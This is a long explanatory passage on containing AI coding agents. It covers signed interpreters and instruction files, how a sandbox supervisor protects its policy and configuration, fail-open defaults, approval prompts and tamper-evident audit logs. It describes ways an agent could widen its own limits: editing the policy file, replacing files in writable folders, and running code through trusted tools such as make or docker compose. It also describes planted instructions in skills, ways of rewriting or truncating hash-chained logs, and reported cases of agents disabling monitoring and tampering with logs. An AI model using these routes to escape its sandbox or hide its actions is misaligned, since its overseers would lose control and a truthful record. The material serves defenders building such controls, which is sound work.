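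Kaspersky's *Enabling and disabling AM-PPL support* describes how the company's product uses this protection. The product has built-in mechanisms for protecting its processes, but by default it delegates that job to Windows. This is a commercial example of ending the regress of guards at the operating system, since a company that specialises in security software still relies on Windows to keep other programs from stopping its own.

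An agent supervisor would benefit from the same protection, since it also has to withstand interference from programs running under the same user. But Microsoft designed the protection for certified anti-malware companies, so Dana couldn't simply turn it on for a supervisor she had written herself.

### A genuine interpreter and a new script

If the signing key hasn't leaked, a valid signature proves that the key's holder signed the program and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't prove that the program is correct, and a distributor could sign Thompson's altered compiler in good faith. It also doesn't prove that the program's inputs are safe, which matters most when the program is an interpreter.

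Suppose the kernel on Dana's test server is set to run only programs with an approved signature. The agent writes a script, `fix.py`, in the project directory and runs it with Python. The kernel checks the Python interpreter, finds the distributor's signature, and starts it. Python then opens `fix.py` and runs it. An earlier edition of the Linux kernel documentation explains that the kernel's check doesn't apply to scripts run this way, because they are "merely text files that are read". The agent's new code therefore runs even though every signature on the server is valid.

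Linux 6.14 added a partial remedy. Before an interpreter runs a script, it can ask the kernel whether the kernel would allow that file to run as a program. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* advises interpreters to ask about a file they have already opened instead of giving its name, to avoid the same check-then-use race that Sandlock has to avoid. Two settings determine what an interpreter should do:

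| Run only scripts the kernel approves | Refuse commands supplied directly | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | The default: the interpreter runs everything |
| On | Off | Trusted users who might run a malicious script by accident |
| Off | On | Services whose scripts have verified contents, but whose access rights aren't ready yet |
| On | On | System services that should run only trusted scripts |

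An ordinary process can turn these settings on, and its child processes inherit them, as they do Landlock rules (Salaün, 2024, *check exec*). Dana's supervisor could therefore set and lock them before starting the agent.

But the settings only work if the interpreter follows them. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel applies IPE's rules to compiled programs automatically. For a script, the interpreter has to request the check, and existing interpreters must be modified to do so. Even then, without a signature policy, the kernel may approve `fix.py` just because the file has execute permission, which the agent can grant to its own files.

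A stricter policy would cause a different problem, because Dana uses the agent to write and run code. If the server refused to run any unsigned script, the agent couldn't test its work. If the supervisor signed the agent's scripts automatically, the signatures would show only that the agent had written them.

Landlock handles this case without examining the script. Python inherits the agent's restrictions, so `fix.py` can't write to `/etc`, no matter who signed the interpreter. According to the kernel documentation, Python on a server should make the new check because its scripts can use any system call and open any file, but a browser's JavaScript engine should already be in a sandbox where scripts can't harm the user's environment. By the same reasoning, Dana can let the agent run unsigned scripts if the sandbox is tight. Signatures are more useful to her on the kernel and the supervisor,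 which have to be genuine for the sandbox to work.

### Signed instructions for agents

Agents also have inputs that resemble programs. Many coding agents read instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` when they start, and users can add skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that Pirch and colleagues examined. *skills registry threat models* (2026) notes that an active skill's text becomes part of the model's standing instructions, and the skill runs with the permissions the user has already granted the session.

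It's hard to tell a planted instruction from a genuine one by examining the file. Resilient Cyber's *your ai agent is running as root* explains that Markdown, the text format of these files, has no schema or validator, so the two look the same to a program. A signature avoids this problem by identifying where the file came from, regardless of what the text means.

An open-source sandbox called nono applies this idea. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, its co-creator Luke Hinds previously built Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software packages, and nono confines agents with Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Before starting the agent, nono looks in the working directory for files that match the patterns in a trust policy. It checks each one in order, as the nono source code describes:

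1. It computes the file's hash and rejects the file if the hash is on a blocklist.
2. It checks that an accompanying signature is valid and matches the file.
3. It checks that the signer is a publisher the policy trusts.

By default, nono refuses to continue if a file fails verification. Dana can choose to get a warning or just a log entry instead. An unsigned file fails even the first time nono checks it, so there is no automatic trust on first use. But nono checks only what the policy covers, and it checks nothing if the policy lists no patterns or files and the project has no signed list.

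After the checks, nono makes the verified files read-only for the session. The signature check only detects changes made before it runs, so the kernel has to keep the agent from rewriting its own instructions afterward.

On Linux, the agent may later ask the nono supervisor for access to another instruction file. The supervisor verifies the file first and, in the default mode, refuses the request without asking Dana if the check fails. It hashes the file again after opening it, in case the file changed after the first check. On macOS, nono can't intercept file access during a session, so an instruction file that appears after the session starts can go unchecked. Before the session starts, nono looks for files that the policy names but the directory lacks.

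The trust policy needs protection too, and nono can require a signature on it. But according to comments in the nono source code, this check doesn't establish who signed the policy, because no higher document lists who may write one. The chain of trust starts when Dana accepts her first policy, much as an SSH user accepts a server's key on the first connection.

A project can also supply its own policy, which nono 0.11.0 combines with the user's. It keeps the stricter mode and merges the blocklists, so a project cannot weaken either. But it also merges the lists of trusted publishers, so a project can add people whose instructions the agent will accept, even though nono describes the combined policy as one that a project cannot weaken. AgentKernel's intersection rule would let a project remove publishers but not add them. Dana should read a project's trust policy before she starts an agent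 there.

Signed instruction files would probably stop much of the planted text in repositories that Dana downloads. They don't help with web pages, issue reports or test output, which the agent also reads and which rarely have signatures. Signed instructions may also be bad. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* warns, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." NVIDIA advises publishers to scan and review a skill before signing the exact directory they will release. The signature covers the scripts and supporting files as well as the instructions, and strict verification fails if somebody adds a file later.

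However, the signature covers only what is in the directory. A skill may install packages from several package managers, and each of those needs its own checks. A signature also doesn't make an instruction binding, so Dana still needs her Landlock rule for `/etc`.

### Who holds the keys

If a machine starts only signed software, the key holders decide what it can start. Free-software campaigners have long objected that this takes control from the owner. A manufacturer can use the check that blocks a corrupted kernel to block a different operating system too, or to stop people using old hardware after official support ends. Many phones and games consoles work this way, and their owners can't add a key.

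But the manufacturer doesn't have to hold the keys. On most PCs, Dana can turn Secure Boot off or replace its keys with her own. She can also add a key through shim, which requires confirmation on the screen at the next start-up, before the operating system runs. An agent with administrator rights could request the change but couldn't normally confirm it. With her own key, Dana can build and sign a kernel and have the firmware reject everyone else's. Verified start-up then gives her more control over the machine, because other people can't quietly change what it runs.

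This reply is weaker for attestation. Even if Dana holds every key on her laptop, a bank or a video service can demand an attestation and refuse to deal with a kernel it doesn't recognise. She can still run that kernel, but they decide what she loses by doing so. But when she asks her own test server for an attestation, she decides which kernels are acceptable. Cloud customers similarly use attested confidential VMs to check machines that somebody else runs.

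Dana also has to protect her private key. If she leaves it in a file that her account can read, and the agent runs under that account without a sandbox, the agent can sign a modified supervisor or a new instruction file. Either would pass every check that relies on her key. She can prevent this by keeping the key under an account the agent can't use, or on a hardware device that signs only when she presses a button. She still has to check each file before signing it, because the device will also sign a file that the agent has altered.

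## How a supervisor protects its own configuration

Suppose the kernel correctly blocks an agent on Dana's laptop from writing outside her project. The sandbox's supervisor reads its policy from `limits.json`, which Dana keeps in the project, so the agent can edit it. On Monday the agent adds her home directory to the list of writable places, perhaps because a test kept failing without it. On Tuesday the supervisor reads the new list and the kernel enforces it, so the agent can now write to her home directory.

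The kernel did its job on both days. It guarantees only that processes stay within the limits they started with, and the supervisor sets those limits again for each run. Let *W<sub>t</sub>* be the set of files that the agent may change during run *t*, and let *S* be the set of files that determine the limits of later runs. Dana needs

*W<sub>t</sub>* ∩ *S* = ∅

If the agent can't write to any file in *S*, the set of files that determine its limits, during Monday's run, then Tuesday's run starts with the same limits, and the same reasoning applies to Wednesday. If the agent can write to even one of those files, it may be able to choose its own limits.

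According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the session already running. A change to the sandbox's file lists takes effect with the next command.

### The protected set

*S* is the protected set, and it contains much more than the policy file. A file belongs to it if changing the file could give code that the agent chose more rights than the sandbox allows, either immediately or later. On a developer's machine, it has five main parts:

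- The policy file, for the reason above.
- The supervisor's program, because an altered supervisor can ignore the policy. Anthropic advises users to install its standalone sandbox program outside every directory that the sandbox can write to.
- Start-up files such as `.bashrc`, which the shell runs with Dana's full rights when she opens a terminal.
- Programs on the search path, the list of directories where the shell looks when Dana types a program's name. The shell uses the first match, so a new program near the front of the list can take the place of a familiar one.
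- Project files that trusted tools run or obey, such as build scripts, editor settings and Git hooks. Git keeps a project's version history, and a hook is a script that Git runs automatically at certain points, such as before it records a new version.

The search path can determine which program builds the sandbox. On Linux, Codex uses the first copy of bubblewrap it finds on that path, according to OpenAI. Claude Code lets an administrator specify bubblewrap's exact location instead.

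Claude Code also has a setting that turns off the sandbox's file limits but keeps its network limits. Anthropic warns that if this setting is on and commands run without approval, a command can write to start-up files, programs on the search path or Claude Code's own settings, and so gain wider access on the next run. The network limits therefore depend on the file limits. For this reason, Claude Code ignores the setting when it comes from a project's files.

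### The confused deputy

Project files are the hardest in the set to protect, because the agent often has to write to them to do its job. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early example of this problem in a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who did not have permission to change the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it with debugging output.

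The operating system did check this access. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides, explains that the system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and it could. The compiler had some rights from the user and others of its own, and the check didn't distinguish between them. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own rights in this way on behalf of someone who lacks them.

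Dana's tools are in the same position as the compiler. For example, `make` builds a project by following the instructions in a file called `Makefile`. When Dana runs `make` in her own terminal, it has all her rights but follows instructions that the agent may have written. The agent never leaves its sandbox, and the kernel checks and allows every access.

The incident convinced Hardy that operating systems need capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, like an open file that one process passes to another. If Tymshare's users had had to give the compiler an open file instead of a file name, it could have written its debugging output only to files they could write to themselves. Dana can get a similar effect by running `make` inside the agent's sandbox, so that the agent's instructions run with only the agent's rights.

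She can therefore keep a file out of the overlap between *W<sub>t</sub>* and *S* either by stopping the agent from writing to it or by confining every tool whose behavior the file controls. Making `.bashrc` read-only has almost no downside. But an agent that can't edit the `Makefile` may not be able to fix the build, so confining `make` is usually better.

Exceptions to the sandbox can undo this protection. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users can list Docker commands to run outside it. One such command, `docker compose`, sets up containers from a file that is often in the project. Anthropic points out that Claude can write such a file and then run the command with the user's full access. If a tool needs only one more directory or website, it's safer to allow access to that within the sandbox than to run the tool outside it.

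### A different owner for the policy

The policy file should belong to an account that the agent's processes can't use, because a file's owner can make a read-only file writable again. If the agent runs under Dana's user ID, the file has to belong to another account, usually root.

On Linux, Claude Code reads an organisation's policy from `/etc/claude-code`, where ordinary users normally can't write. Anthropic notes that users can write to this directory under WSL on Windows, and that a developer with administrator rights can edit the policy on any system. Because of such edits by administrators, some companies use device-management software that restores the policy on a schedule.

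Suppose Dana gives the agent its own account, `agent`, and puts both accounts in the group `dev` so that they can share the project. The project folder and its `Makefile` belong to that group. The table shows how ordinary file permissions apply to five files, with no other sandbox.

| File | Owner and mode | Folder's owner and mode | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/etc/agent/policy.json` | root, `rw-r--r--` | root, `rwxr-xr-x` | Read it |
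| `/usr/local/bin/supervisor` | root, `rwxr-xr-x` | root, `rwxr-xr-x` | Read and run it |
| `/home/dana/.bashrc` | Dana, `rw-r--r--` | Dana, `rwx--x--x` | Read it |
| `/home/dana/project/Makefile` | Dana, `rw-rw-r--` | Dana, `rwxrwxr-x` | Read, edit and replace it |
| `/home/dana/project/limits.json` | root, `r--r--r--` | Dana, `rwxrwxr-x` | Read and replace it, but not edit it |

The folder's permissions matter as much as the file's. Root owns the policy file, `limits.json`, and its mode gives nobody write permission, but because the agent can write to the project folder, it can delete the file and create a new one with the same name. A supervisor that opens the policy by name will then read the agent's version.

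If Dana moves the policy into a subfolder that only Dana can write to, the agent can still rename the subfolder and create another in its place, because the subfolder's name is stored in the project folder, where the agent can write. To protect a file, Dana has to keep the agent from writing to any folder on the path to it. `/etc/agent/policy.json` meets this condition because root owns every folder above it and the agent can't write to any of them.

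Linux has a partial remedy called the sticky bit. In a folder with this bit set, an ordinary user can delete or rename a file only if they own the file or the folder. This would protect `limits.json`, but it would also stop the agent from replacing source files that Dana created, and Git and many editors update a file by replacing it.

A supervisor can also check who owns the policy file and accept it only if the owner is root. It would then reject the replacement file, which would belong to `agent`. The supervisor should check the file it has already opened, to avoid another check-then-use race. This check is useful, but keeping the policy out of the project is better.

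### Read-only folders in a writable project

Some protected files have to stay in the project because tools look for them there. Landlock can't make an exception inside a directory that it permits, but a launcher can use bubblewrap to make the project writable and then mount a protected folder inside it as read-only. This also prevents the agent from replacing the folder, because the kernel doesn't allow a mount point to be renamed or deleted.

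According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only in each writable directory, along with everything inside them. In projects where `.git` is a file that points to a Git directory elsewhere, Codex makes that directory read-only too. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines write access to include creating, renaming and deleting files, so read-only access excludes all three.

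Codex's default sandbox protects all of `.git`. Git writes there whenever it records a commit, so an agent can't commit its work from inside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the `hooks` folder and the `config` file within `.git`, so the agent can still commit. This is more convenient, but unlike Codex's broader rule, it works only if Anthropic has identified every file in `.git` that could cause code to run.

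Elsewhere in the project, Claude Code protects its own settings, skills and hooks, along with shell start-up files and the settings folders of common code editors. Users can't exempt individual files from this protection and can turn it off only by turning off file isolation altogether.

The protection sometimes interferes with ordinary work. If a Git merge has to replace a protected file, it fails with the message "unable to unlink old", and Claude may then offer to rerun the merge outside the sandbox. Dana could run the merge herself in another terminal, but she should first check what it will change.

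Files that don't exist yet also need protection, because the agent could create a settings file in a project that has none. On Linux, Claude Code puts an empty read-only placeholder where the file would go while a sandboxed command runs. If something kills the session before Claude Code removes the placeholders, later sessions may not be able to save the user's permission choices. OpenAI describes `.agents` and `.codex` as protected when they exist as directories. Codex's Linux sandbox also blocks protected paths that don't exist by mounting an empty device over the first missing part of the path.

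On macOS, Anthropic's standalone sandbox program checks its list of protected files at each write, so the list also applies to repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the program builds the list once, at launch, so the list reliably covers the top of the project but not a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable directories after unattended runs and, on Linux, anything the session created.

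To run all of Claude Code inside this program, Dana has to let it write to its own configuration directory. A session could then leave behind a hook or a tool server that runs without the sandbox next time. Anthropic advises blocking writes to the other paths from which Claude Code loads its configuration.

### A policy fixed at the start

OpenShell, the open-source sandbox that Red Hat also offers, fixes much of its policy when it creates a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* divides the settings into static and dynamic. The static settings determine which files the agent can use, how OpenShell applies Landlock and which user the agent runs as. To change them, Dana would have to destroy the sandbox and create another. The network rules are dynamic, so she could change them while the agent was working.

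The static rules protect against persuasion as well as direct interference. If the agent asks Dana for access to another directory, she can't grant it during the session, even if the request sounds sensible. According to NVIDIA, neither a user's command nor a policy reload can change the file rules of a running sandbox.

The division between the two kinds of settings also reflects how each rule works. A process can't recover rights it has given up through Landlock, so loosening the file rules requires a new process anyway. The network rules apply in a proxy outside the sandbox, where they are easy to replace. Claude Code starts a fresh sandbox for each command, so it can change the file rules between commands. This is convenient but gives Dana less protection against a hasty decision.

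A virtual machine with its own disk separates an agent from the host's files more strongly than OpenShell's file isolation does, because it doesn't expose those files at all, although NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate an AI agent* (2026) calls OpenShell's isolation the strongest available method. Locking OpenShell's policy also protects only the current sandbox. If the agent can write to the file that OpenShell reads when it creates the next sandbox, it can change that sandbox's policy.

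### Settings that come with a repository

A repository can include settings for the agents that work on it, so that a team can share its configuration. But anyone who can contribute to the repository can also change these settings, and Dana may not read them before she starts the agent. Repository settings should therefore be able to tighten her limits but not loosen them.

Claude Code's usual order of precedence doesn't guarantee this. If several sources set the same value, Claude Code uses the one highest in this list:

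1. managed settings, which an organisation supplies
2. settings on the command line, for one session
3. the user's local settings for the project
4. the project's shared settings
5. the user's settings for all projects

This order suits ordinary preferences, because a team can choose what works for its project and Dana can still override that choice locally. But it also lets a repository override the settings Dana wrote for all her projects, so Anthropic has added exceptions for settings where that would be a security risk. Since version 2.1.285, for example, a project can no longer allow commands to run outside the sandbox if Dana's own settings forbid it.

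Lists work differently, because Claude Code generally merges them. Suppose that source *i* supplies a list *A<sub>i</sub>* of permitted websites and a list *D<sub>i</sub>* of blocked ones. If *n* sources count, commands can reach the websites in

(*A*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *A<sub>n</sub>*) − (*D*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *D<sub>n</sub>*)

without further approval. Adding a website to any *D<sub>i</sub>* can only reduce this set, while adding one to an *A<sub>i</sub>* can enlarge it. Merging is therefore safe for prohibitions but not for permissions, which is the same problem that nono has with its lists of trusted publishers.

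Claude Code treats the two kinds of permission rule differently, perhaps for this reason. A repository's prohibitions apply immediately, but its permissions take effect only after the user decides to trust the folder. That decision covers many settings at once, so Dana might trust a folder to get the team's test commands and also accept permissions she hasn't read.

An organisation can go further by making Claude Code's sandbox "admin-required". Claude Code then ignores repository settings that loosen the sandbox, including lists of commands to run outside it. Developers can still loosen many of the limits through their own settings unless the organisation locks those settings too. Codex lets an organisation list the permission profiles its developers may use and refuses all others, including any built-in profiles that OpenAI adds later.

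### Failing open and failing closed

All these rules depend on the sandbox starting. If part of it is missing or broken, the supervisor can fail open (let the agent run with fewer limits) or fail closed (refuse to run it).

Saltzer and Schroeder gave a good reason to prefer failing closed. Somebody soon complains if a mechanism wrongly refuses access, but a mechanism that wrongly allows it may go unnoticed for a long time because everything seems to work. A missing sandbox is a fault of the second kind, since the agent can still do all its usual work, probably with fewer errors.

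Anthropic, NVIDIA and OpenAI have made different choices, and the defaults can vary even within one product:

| System | Problem | Default result | Open or closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The sandbox can't start | Runs commands without it | Open |
| Claude Code | The organisation's policy file isn't valid JSON, the format it requires | Refuses to start | Closed |
| Claude Code | The user has no permission to read the organisation's only policy | Starts without the policy | Open |
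| Anthropic's standalone sandbox | Its default settings file is missing | Starts with no network access and very few writable places | Closed |
| OpenShell | The kernel doesn't support Landlock | Warns and continues without Landlock | Open |
| OpenShell | A policy file on disk breaks the rules for a valid policy | Uses a restrictive policy instead | Closed |
| Codex, with automatic review | The reviewer's answer is unreadable | Doesn't perform the action | Closed |

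The mode `rw-r--r--` suits the policy file better than `rw-------`, because a policy has to be safe from changes but rarely needs to be secret. If an administrator chose `rw-------` for extra safety, only root could read the policy, and Claude Code, running as Dana, would start without it.

The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit when its sandbox is unavailable. If an organisation gives this setting an invalid value, Claude Code ignores it and can run without the sandbox, because Anthropic doesn't want one mistake to stop every developer in a company from working. Claude Code treats an invalid value for nearly every other on-off sandbox setting as the strictest choice. If the organisation's list of blocked websites contains an invalid entry, Claude Code also ignores its list of permitted websites until somebody fixes the error, so that the permissions never apply without the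 accompanying prohibitions.

OpenShell's default, `best_effort`, is more understandable, because the same policy may have to work in containers with different directories, and refusing to start because an unused directory is missing would be a nuisance. But under this setting OpenShell also continues without Landlock when it can open none of the listed paths or, much more seriously, when the kernel lacks Landlock. With the alternative, `hard_requirement`, OpenShell aborts in all these cases. A setting that allowed missing directories but still required Landlock would help. Without one, Dana should choose `hard_requirement` and list only directories that exist.

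Dana should also test the sandbox, since one that has failed open looks much like one that works. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in the home directory, which should fail unless the policy allows it. Claude has to run the command, because commands that Dana types in Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

### The cost of letting people change the settings

Dana will have to change her policy as projects move, tools need new websites, and she finds mistakes in the first version. She can start with a stricter policy if it is easy to change. If every change requires her to log in as root and restart the agent, she may give the agent overly broad rights at the start to avoid the trouble.

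Approval prompts make changes easy, but they make the person who answers them part of the trusted computing base. The agent can't write to the settings file, but it can run a command that triggers a prompt, and Dana's answer can change the file. When she chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves a rule in her local settings for that project.

If the command later fails inside the sandbox, Claude can retry it outside, and Anthropic says that a rule allowing the command also approves the retry without another prompt. By allowing the command, Dana may have meant only that it was safe inside the sandbox. She can add a rule that requires a prompt for each attempt outside the sandbox, or she can forbid these attempts. If she forbids them, she has to run some commands herself, so she still has to judge whether they are safe.

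Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project, adds two warnings to Claude Code's display to make such requests harder to miss. One is a line that always shows whether the sandbox is on, and the other is a banner that appears with each request to run a command outside it. According to the guide, a user would then have to overlook both warnings as well as approve the prompt. This probably helps with occasional requests, but the guide includes no measurements, and people who tire of prompts may get used to banners too.

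Codex can send approval requests to a second AI agent instead of a person. This reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, and Codex blocks the action if the review fails or takes too long. The reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can make mistakes, and any action it wrongly approves may run outside the sandbox. If Dana used this reviewer, the trusted computing base would still include a fallible approver.

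OpenShell's division into static and dynamic settings is a reasonable compromise. Dana rarely changes which user the agent runs as or which system directories it can read, so recreating the sandbox for those changes isn't much of a burden. She may need to give the agent access to a new website several times a day, and a prompt is more practical for that. But a setting that changes often can still be risky, especially if the agent can already read her private files.

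## How a supervisor protects its audit log

Suppose Dana lets her agent contact a new website on Monday, and on Friday she wants to know what it did there. Her settings show only what she allowed, so she needs a log of what the agent did. She needs it most when the agent, or whoever planted its instructions, might try to hide those actions.

A log can mislead her in four ways:

- Entries are missing, because the recorder never wrote them or because somebody removed them.
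- Somebody has altered an entry, so that "opened the SSH key" now reads "opened the README".
- Somebody has cut off the end. These entries are missing too, but the gap is harder to notice because everything that remains is genuine and in order.
- The log contains false entries, which describe things that never happened.

According to Abdollahi and colleagues, audits after recent incidents found that some AI agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs to conceal what they did. Human intruders also routinely tamper with logs. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that analysts saw signs of log tampering in 72% of attack investigations. An agent could also damage a log by accident, for example by deleting old files to free disk space.

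### The agent must not write its own record

*The agent cannot guard itself*, an essay on a personal blog, says the first rule of audit logs is that a process must not write the log of its own actions. It claims that nearly all agent logs break this rule, including the session logs of Claude Code and the code editor Cursor.

A log written by the agent's own program is useful for finding out why a task went wrong, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent misbehaved. The agent's commands may be able to edit the file, and locking it afterwards doesn't add entries that the program never wrote. Even a program that logs accurately can record only the information available to it. It can record that it ran the test suite, but not which files the tests opened.

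The recorder therefore has to observe events itself. The supervisor can record every request that has to pass through it, such as a connection through its proxy or a request for more access, and the kernel can record every system call. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes Linux's audit system, in which part of the kernel creates entries according to the administrator's rules and a program running as root stores them in files that root owns.

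A supervisor that intercepts system calls has to avoid the check-then-use race here too, or it may log the wrong server. A supervisor that makes the connection itself, as Sandlock's does, can record the address it used.

### A log that belongs to another user

Dana can protect the log much like the policy file, by running the supervisor under its own account and keeping the log in a folder where only that account can write. The log's mode should be stricter than the policy's, `rw-------` rather than `rw-r--r--`, because logged commands may contain passwords.

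The agent can still influence what the supervisor writes. Linux allows line breaks in file names. If the supervisor writes one entry per line and copies file names unchanged, the agent could make it log a false entry by creating a file whose name looks like the end of one entry followed by another complete entry. To prevent this, the supervisor should encode characters such as line breaks and get facts like the user ID from the kernel, not from text that the agent supplied.

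The agent can also produce an enormous number of true entries, which may bury the important ones and eventually fill the disk. The agent can then erase its own history if the recorder overwrites its oldest entries, or work unobserved if the recorder silently stops. HardLog, an audit system by Ahmad and colleagues, avoids both problems. When its storage is nearly full, it keeps the old entries and makes the computer pause any program whose next action would need recording. This approach, called failing closed, lets the agent halt the machine by filling the log, so the log needs plenty of room. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that a company computer produces at most about a gigabyte of log data a day, at which rate 64 GB would last about two months.

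Separate ownership does not protect the log from an agent that gains administrator rights. It also lets the supervisor rewrite its own log, so a bug in the supervisor could destroy the record.

### Append-only files and locked audit rules

Linux can mark a file as append-only, which lets programs add to the end of the file but not change its existing content, shorten it, rename it or delete it. Setting or removing the mark takes an administrator's privilege that the supervisor doesn't need for its normal work. If the supervisor runs without that privilege, it can't alter past log entries, even if it has a bug or an agent takes it over. The mark slightly complicates log rotation, which limits a log's size, usually by renaming the full file and starting a new one. An administrator's tool has to remove the mark briefly to do that.

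The audit rules need protection too, because the easiest way to keep actions out of the log is to turn off recording. An administrator can lock the Linux audit configuration so that the kernel refuses changes to the rules, even from root, until the machine restarts. Changing the rules then requires a restart, which someone might notice.

Both measures help most against a supervisor or an agent without full administrator (root) rights. Root can remove the append-only mark, and locked rules don't protect the files that store the entries. Protecting the log from root requires enforcing the append-only rule somewhere that root on this computer can't reach.

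HardLog stores the audit log on a separate device, which in the prototype is a small single-board computer connected by USB. The device tracks where the next entry goes, and that position only moves forward, so the host computer can add entries but can't overwrite old ones. Only a remote administrator with the right cryptographic key can delete entries to free space. Write-once drives give similar protection without a key, but somebody has to replace them by hand when they fill up.

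An append-only log can still receive false entries, since anyone who controls the recorder can add whatever they like.

### Chaining the entries

Most supervisors have to keep their logs on an ordinary disk, where somebody might change them. A hash chain makes such changes show. Each entry carries a hash computed from its own content and the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i*−1), *m*(*i*))

Here *m*(*i*) is the content of entry *i*, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. A real log would use a function such as SHA-256 for H. To keep the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, let each entry's content be a two-digit number, let *h*(0) be 50, and let H(*h*, *m*) be the last two digits of 7*h* + *m*. This function would be useless for security, because anyone can find two entries with the same hash, but it links the entries in the same way as SHA-256 would.

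Suppose the supervisor records four events, and somebody later changes the second one to "Opens the README", which has the number 21.

| Entry | Content | *m*(*i*) | *h*(*i*) as recorded | *h*(*i*) recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test run starts | 12 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | Opens the SSH key | 45 | 79 | 55 |
| 3 | Contacts a website | 30 | 83 | 15 |
| 4 | Deletes a backup | 71 | 52 | 76 |

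If the intruder changes only the text of entry 2, the chain alone reveals it. Dana calculates 7 × 62 + 21 = 455, which gives 55, but the log contains 79.

A more careful intruder also replaces the last three hashes with the values in the right-hand column. Anyone who can write to the file can do this, because H is not secret. Every step now passes the check, and Dana cannot tell from the file that the chain once ended in 52 instead of 76.

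Cutting off entry 4 is even easier. The hashes of the remaining entries, 62, 79 and 83, are all correct, so the log looks like it came from a session that ended a little earlier.

Dana can detect both of these changes if she keeps a copy of the latest hash, 52, where the intruder can't change it. The altered log ends in 76 and the shortened one in 83. This one hash is enough to check the whole log, because a change to any earlier entry also changes the final hash.

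The copy covers only the entries written before she made it. If her last copy was 83, made after entry 3, she can still detect the change to entry 2, because the recalculated value at that point is 15. But she can't detect the loss of entry 4, because a three-entry log ending in 83 matches her copy. The supervisor therefore has to send out new copies regularly.

The sandbox nono makes its copy at the end of the session. According to *The agent cannot guard itself*, nono's supervisor builds a hash tree and a hash chain in its own memory, then signs the result with a key that the agent can't reach. The essay says that shortening the chain breaks it, but that is true only because the final value is signed. It also says that people can verify the record later without trusting the machine it came from, but they can verify only that nobody changed the record after nono signed it. If an intruder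 took over the supervisor or the kernel halfway through the session, the signature would cover whatever the intruder had put in.

A mismatch also doesn't show Dana what the log contained before somebody changed it. Ahmad and colleagues add that such checks raise false alarms. A crash can destroy entries or hashes still in memory, and the damaged log then looks much like a tampered one.

### Keys that the recorder erases

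Anyone can recalculate a hash chain because it contains no secret. The recorder could add one by using a message authentication code (MAC), which works like a hash but also needs a key. Without the key, nobody can compute the right value for a changed entry. But the recorder needs the key for every entry, so it has to keep the key in memory. An intruder who takes over the recorder gets the key and can rewrite the whole log with valid MACs.

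The solution is to use each key once and then destroy it. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define what such a log should achieve: an intruder who takes over the machine today still can't change, insert, remove or reorder yesterday's entries without detection. This property is called forward security. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a similar scheme that also chains the entries. In simplified form, it starts with a random key *k*(1), which Dana also stores on another machine. For each entry, the recorder computes a tag and the next key:

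*t*(*i*) = MAC(*k*(*i*), *t*(*i*−1), *m*(*i*))

*k*(*i*+1) = H(*k*(*i*))

It then erases *k*(*i*). Their patent, *Event auditing system*, claims this combination of making each tag depend on the previous tag and deriving each key by hashing the previous key.

If an intruder takes over the recorder after the fourth entry, the only key in memory is *k*(5). To change entry 2 convincingly, the intruder needs *k*(2), but H is one-way, so they can't calculate earlier keys from *k*(5). Dana can calculate all the later keys from her copy of *k*(1) and check every tag.

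Dana no longer needs a stream of outside copies to detect a change to an old entry, because one stored secret covers the whole log. Deletions from the end are still hard to detect. The intruder can delete entry 4 and leave three entries with valid tags. If anything follows them, Dana will notice, because the next entry would need a tag made with *k*(4), which no longer exists. But if nothing follows, the machine may have been off. The recorder can reduce this doubt by writing an entry every few seconds even when nothing happens, and a closing entry when it shuts down normally, so that a log that stops without a closing entry is suspicious.

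*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a scheme that also keeps an intruder from reading entries made before the takeover. This would be useful for an agent's log, which may contain private file names and commands.

The scheme has some practical weaknesses. The recorder has to erase each key completely, including any copy that the operating system has written to disk. Whoever holds *k*(1) can forge the log as well as check it, so Dana can't use the log to convince someone who doesn't trust her. Public-key signatures avoid this but take more computation. Mishra and Sekar report in *Sealing the Window* that losing one record in earlier systems of this kind made it impossible to verify the ones after it. Their system, WinSeal, derives each record's key from its sequence number, so Dana could still verify the records on either side of a gap.

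From the moment of the takeover, the intruder has the current key and can write false entries with perfectly valid tags.

### Copies on another machine

Tags and chains detect tampering, but Dana can recover deleted entries only if she has copies somewhere else. In WinSeal, the recorder sends its entries over an encrypted connection to a remote server, which lets the computer add records but not change or remove them. Even an intruder with root on Dana's laptop can't change or remove entries that have already arrived. If the supervisor's login had ordinary rights on the server, an intruder could use it to delete the copies.

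When a machine loses its network connection, log entries accumulate on it until the connection returns. Mishra and Sekar therefore recommend also using tags where the connection is unreliable, as it often is on laptops. The server preserves most of the evidence, and the tags show whether anything is missing from the rest.

Dana could also use a ledger, an append-only list that somebody else runs and several people can consult. If she wants to keep her agent's activity private, she can publish only the latest hash, which reveals nothing useful about the entries. She then also relies on the ledger's operator, who could defeat the purpose by showing her one version of the list and an investigator another. People who check the log therefore have to be sure they are looking at the current, genuine list.

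### The delay before an entry is safe

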